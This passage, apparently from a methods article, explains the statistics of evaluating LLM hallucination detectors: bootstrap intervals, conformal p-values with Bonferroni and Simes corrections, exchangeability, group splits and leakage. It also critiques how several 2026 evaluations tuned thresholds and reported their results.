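The number of answers drawn also matters. To compare their F1 on a benchmark of 400 prompts with published results on 380, Goehausen and Sousa draw subsamples of 380 from their own 400 predictions. Their interval is 0.837 to 0.854, well above a rival's 0.809. But subsamples that each leave out only 20 of 400 prompts are nearly the same, so they show little of the variation that new prompts would bring. If no prompt appears twice in a subsample, as the narrow interval suggests, a proper bootstrap interval would be about 4.5 times as wide, from roughly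 0.81 to 0.88, and the rival would be at its edge.

A confidence interval for the optimism, the gap between same-question and different-question calibration, has to include the random variation from tuning. The builder first separates the two sets of questions, then resamples each set with replacement, retunes on it and rescores. Resampling before the split could put copies of one question in both sets. Reducing the gap's standard error from about 0.03 with 400 test answers to 0.005 would take 36 times as many answers, or 14,400, so averaging over many LLMs and datasets is usually easier.

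### Limiting false alarms with a guarantee

A builder who needs a guaranteed limit on false alarms can choose thresholds with statistical tests. Suppose a company wants to be 95% sure its detector flags at most 10% of correct answers. It lists 20 thresholds in advance and has 200 correct calibration answers, each to a different question. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%. If the rate were exactly 10%, the chance of 12 or fewer false alarms would be 3.2%, and of 13 or fewer, 5.7%. A threshold tested on its own therefore passes with at most 12 false alarms, a measured rate of 6%.

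With 20 thresholds, an unsafe one could pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by 20, so a threshold passes only with eight or fewer false alarms. A better method relies on the fact that lower thresholds always flag more answers. The company tests the thresholds from highest to lowest, each at the full 5% level, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. This needs no correction because the company can end up with an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe one it reaches, which happens at most 5% of the time. With either method, a stricter threshold also misses more hallucinations.

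Multiple testing can also combine several detector scores. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* takes this approach, using conformal p-values. For a new answer with score $s$ and $n$ correct calibration answers with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

A small $p$ means that few correct answers score as high as the new one. If the new answer is also correct and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so $p$ is at most 0.10 no more than 10% of the time. If five independent scores could each flag an answer at 0.10, up to 41% of correct answers would be flagged. Bonferroni flags an answer only if at least one of the five p-values is at most 0.02. The Simes rule sorts the p-values and flags the answer if the smallest is at most 0.02, or the second smallest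 is at most 0.04, and so on up to 0.10 for the largest. With p-values of 0.03, 0.035, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60, Bonferroni doesn't flag the answer, but the Simes rule does because the second value is below 0.04. Bonferroni keeps false alarms within 10% however the scores are related, while the Simes rule can exceed 10% for some kinds of dependence.

All of this assumes that the calibration answers and the new answer are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint distribution. This holds if each answer is to a different, randomly chosen question, but not if the calibration set has ten answers to each of 20 questions and the new answer is to a 21st. In the extreme case, all ten answers to a question get the same score, so the 200 calibration answers have only 20 different scores. The smallest nominal p-value is still 1/201, which is below a 1% target, so the detector can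 raise flags. It flags a correct answer whenever that answer scores above all 20 calibration questions' answers, which happens once in 21 times, or 4.8% of the time instead of 1%.

The remedy is to pick one answer per question at random and keep it only if it is correct. If the answers picked for all 20 questions were correct, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/21, so the detector would never raise a flag at the 1% target. This is appropriate, because 20 questions are too few to support such a strict limit. Picking only from the correct answers to each question would give too much weight to questions the LLM rarely gets right. A question it gets right once in ten attempts would count as much as one it always gets right, although users see correct answers to the second question ten times as often.

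The builder also has to choose the layer, weights and other settings with different questions from those used to compute the p-values. Otherwise, the detector will be fitted to the calibration answers, and their scores will no longer be comparable with those of new answers.

### Four evaluations from 2026

Chen and colleagues follow the procedure most closely. They set one threshold per detector on 100 pairs of statements from 100 videos, none of which appear in the test set, and froze it. Their rule leaves no room for judgement because it picks the threshold that gets the most pairs right and breaks ties with four further criteria, the last of which favours the lower threshold. They report results for both the tuning pairs and the test set, so readers can see how much better each detector did on the tuning pairs.

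| Detector | Pairs right in calibration | Pairs right in the test |
|---|---|---|
| EMScore | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| PAC-S | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Owl-Con | 38.0% | 33.1% |
| FIFA | 36.0% | 34.6% |

All four detectors scored lower on the test than in calibration, by 3.9 points on average, as one would expect if tuning had fitted chance features of the calibration pairs. But no drop is larger than two standard errors, and they all used the same 100 calibration pairs, which may have been a little easier. Reporting the calibration scores instead of the test scores would have almost doubled the figure for PAC-S.

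The frozen threshold applies to all eight kinds of error in the benchmark, but it works much better for some than for others. Owl-Con rejects false statements about objects and their properties 33 percentage points more often than false statements about actions, event order and camera movements. A separate threshold for each kind of error might work better, but the 100 calibration pairs would provide only about a dozen pairs to set each one.

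Li and colleagues standardise the data instead. *OpenHalDet* gives all 16 detectors the same LLM answers, labels and 60/20/20 split, so no detector can benefit from an easier test set. The split keeps the share of hallucinated answers equal in the three parts. That alone doesn't keep related questions in the same part, and SQuAD, one of the datasets, has several questions about each passage. A single split also can't show how much a ranking depends on which questions land in which part, so repeating the comparison with several splits would be useful.

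In *PARALLAX*, a test of 22 detection methods, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) reduced the number of choices by fixing the layers for their own classifiers before seeing any results. For all 12 LLMs, these classifiers used hidden states from layers 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the way through the model. Fixing the layers doesn't seem to have reduced performance. A simple classifier on the fixed layers had a mean AUROC of 0.883 on the benchmark HaluBench and 0.718 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.879 and 0.706 for their version of the Azaria-Mitchell classifier, which selects its single layer by cross-validation. The comparison isn't exact, since one classifier uses several layers and the other uses one. The choice of depths also drew on earlier research, which had found signs of truthfulness in the upper third of the layers.

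A group split is still needed when the layers are fixed. The TruthfulQA data in *PARALLAX* contain one right and one wrong answer to each of 817 questions, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their 80/20 split as stratified by label. If the split assigned the two answers to a question separately, about 80% of the test answers had a counterpart with the opposite label in the training set. This would tend to lower the scores of weak detectors, as in Yen's experiment with altered passages.

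Goehausen and Sousa run the same detector on two sets of folds. One assigns prompts at random and provides the headline result, and the other keeps near-duplicates in the same fold. The difference in F1 estimates how much the near-duplicates contribute. Other researchers could easily copy this comparison, but the grouped result should be the headline because it is closer to what users will get on new prompts.

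Some of their other checks are less convincing. To rule out leakage, they shuffle the labels, score the existing predictions against them and get an AUROC of 0.51. Shuffled labels would give about 0.5 even if the detector had memorised every near-duplicate, because shuffling breaks the link between the memorised labels and the new ones. A real test would give each group a random label, retrain the detector and check whether it does better than chance on the random folds.

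Their description of the headline threshold is also inconsistent. They write in one passage that they chose it on the held-out predictions they then scored, and in another that they chose it on separate validation data. In some comparisons with rivals, they reset the threshold on the test prompts to match a rival's false-alarm rate, which they acknowledge slightly overstates the result. For most rivals, they show the matched result only if it improves on their headline figure, so readers don't see the cases where matching lowered the score. On one benchmark of 125 prompts, matching raises F1 from 80.2% to 91.9%. A user with labels for the same kind of prompt could get part of that gain.

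### What to report

A paper can show the effect of tuning by reporting the same detector under three conditions. This example is invented:

| Configuration | Test AUROC | Labels used for tuning | Configurations tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Different-question calibration | 0.79 | 400 | 20 |
| Same-question calibration (oracle tuning) | 0.80 | 400 | 20 |

If the 95% interval for the gap between the last two rows is −0.02 to 0.04, tuning probably improves the detector a little, and the effect of shared questions is between slightly negative and moderate. The middle row is the result to compare with other papers.

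The same-question row should use freshly sampled answers. Some papers instead choose the configuration that scores best on the test answers and report that score. It can't be lower than the different-question result if both come from the same list of configurations, so a positive gap doesn't show that calibrating on the same questions helps.

Researchers should count every configuration they tried, including abandoned layers, prompts and distance measures, because the inflation depends on how many they tried, not how many they report. The number of labels matters even for detectors that supposedly need none. For example, Li and colleagues list MIND as unsupervised but fit it to labels.

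Even the direction of a score can depend on labels. HalluShift measures how much an LLM's hidden state changes between two layers, and the version that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested fits nothing to labels. Its AUROC on HaluBench was 0.31, well below chance. Reversing the scores would give 0.69, higher than most of the other label-free methods on that benchmark. A researcher who reversed them after seeing the test results would add 0.38 to the reported AUROC with a single yes-or-no choice. The direction therefore has to come from theory or from the calibration set.

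### Costs and remaining problems

| Protocol | Main cost | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting by group | Manual checks of similar questions | Links that nobody finds |
| Configurations listed in advance | A better setting may be missing from the list | The list may draw on earlier results from the same benchmark |
| Nested cross-validation | About four times as many fits in the example | Wide intervals if there are few questions |
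| One answer per question | A reference answer for every new question | No within-question AUROC |
| Guaranteed false-alarm limit | More missed hallucinations | The guarantee fails if users ask other kinds of questions |

No split removes a shortcut that is present in every group. In HaluEval, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu used it, the prompt already contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A baseline that compares only the wording of the answers, without access to the LLM, had an AUROC of 0.98. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.96, but only 0.62 when the LLM wrote its answers freely. The text-only baseline exposed the shortcut, which keeping all versions of each question together would not have done. A judge's bias against long answers also remains however the data is split.

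Testing once is also hard to enforce on a public benchmark. Suppose 50 teams each test one detector once, and all 50 detectors are equally good. With 200 answers of each kind, a true AUROC of 0.80 and unrelated errors across detectors, the best of the 50 should score about 0.85 by luck alone. Each team followed the protocol, but anyone who reads only about the winner sees a score as inflated as if one team had tried 50 configurations and reported the best. The benchmark's builder can limit this by keeping some labelled questions private and retesting the leading detectors on them.
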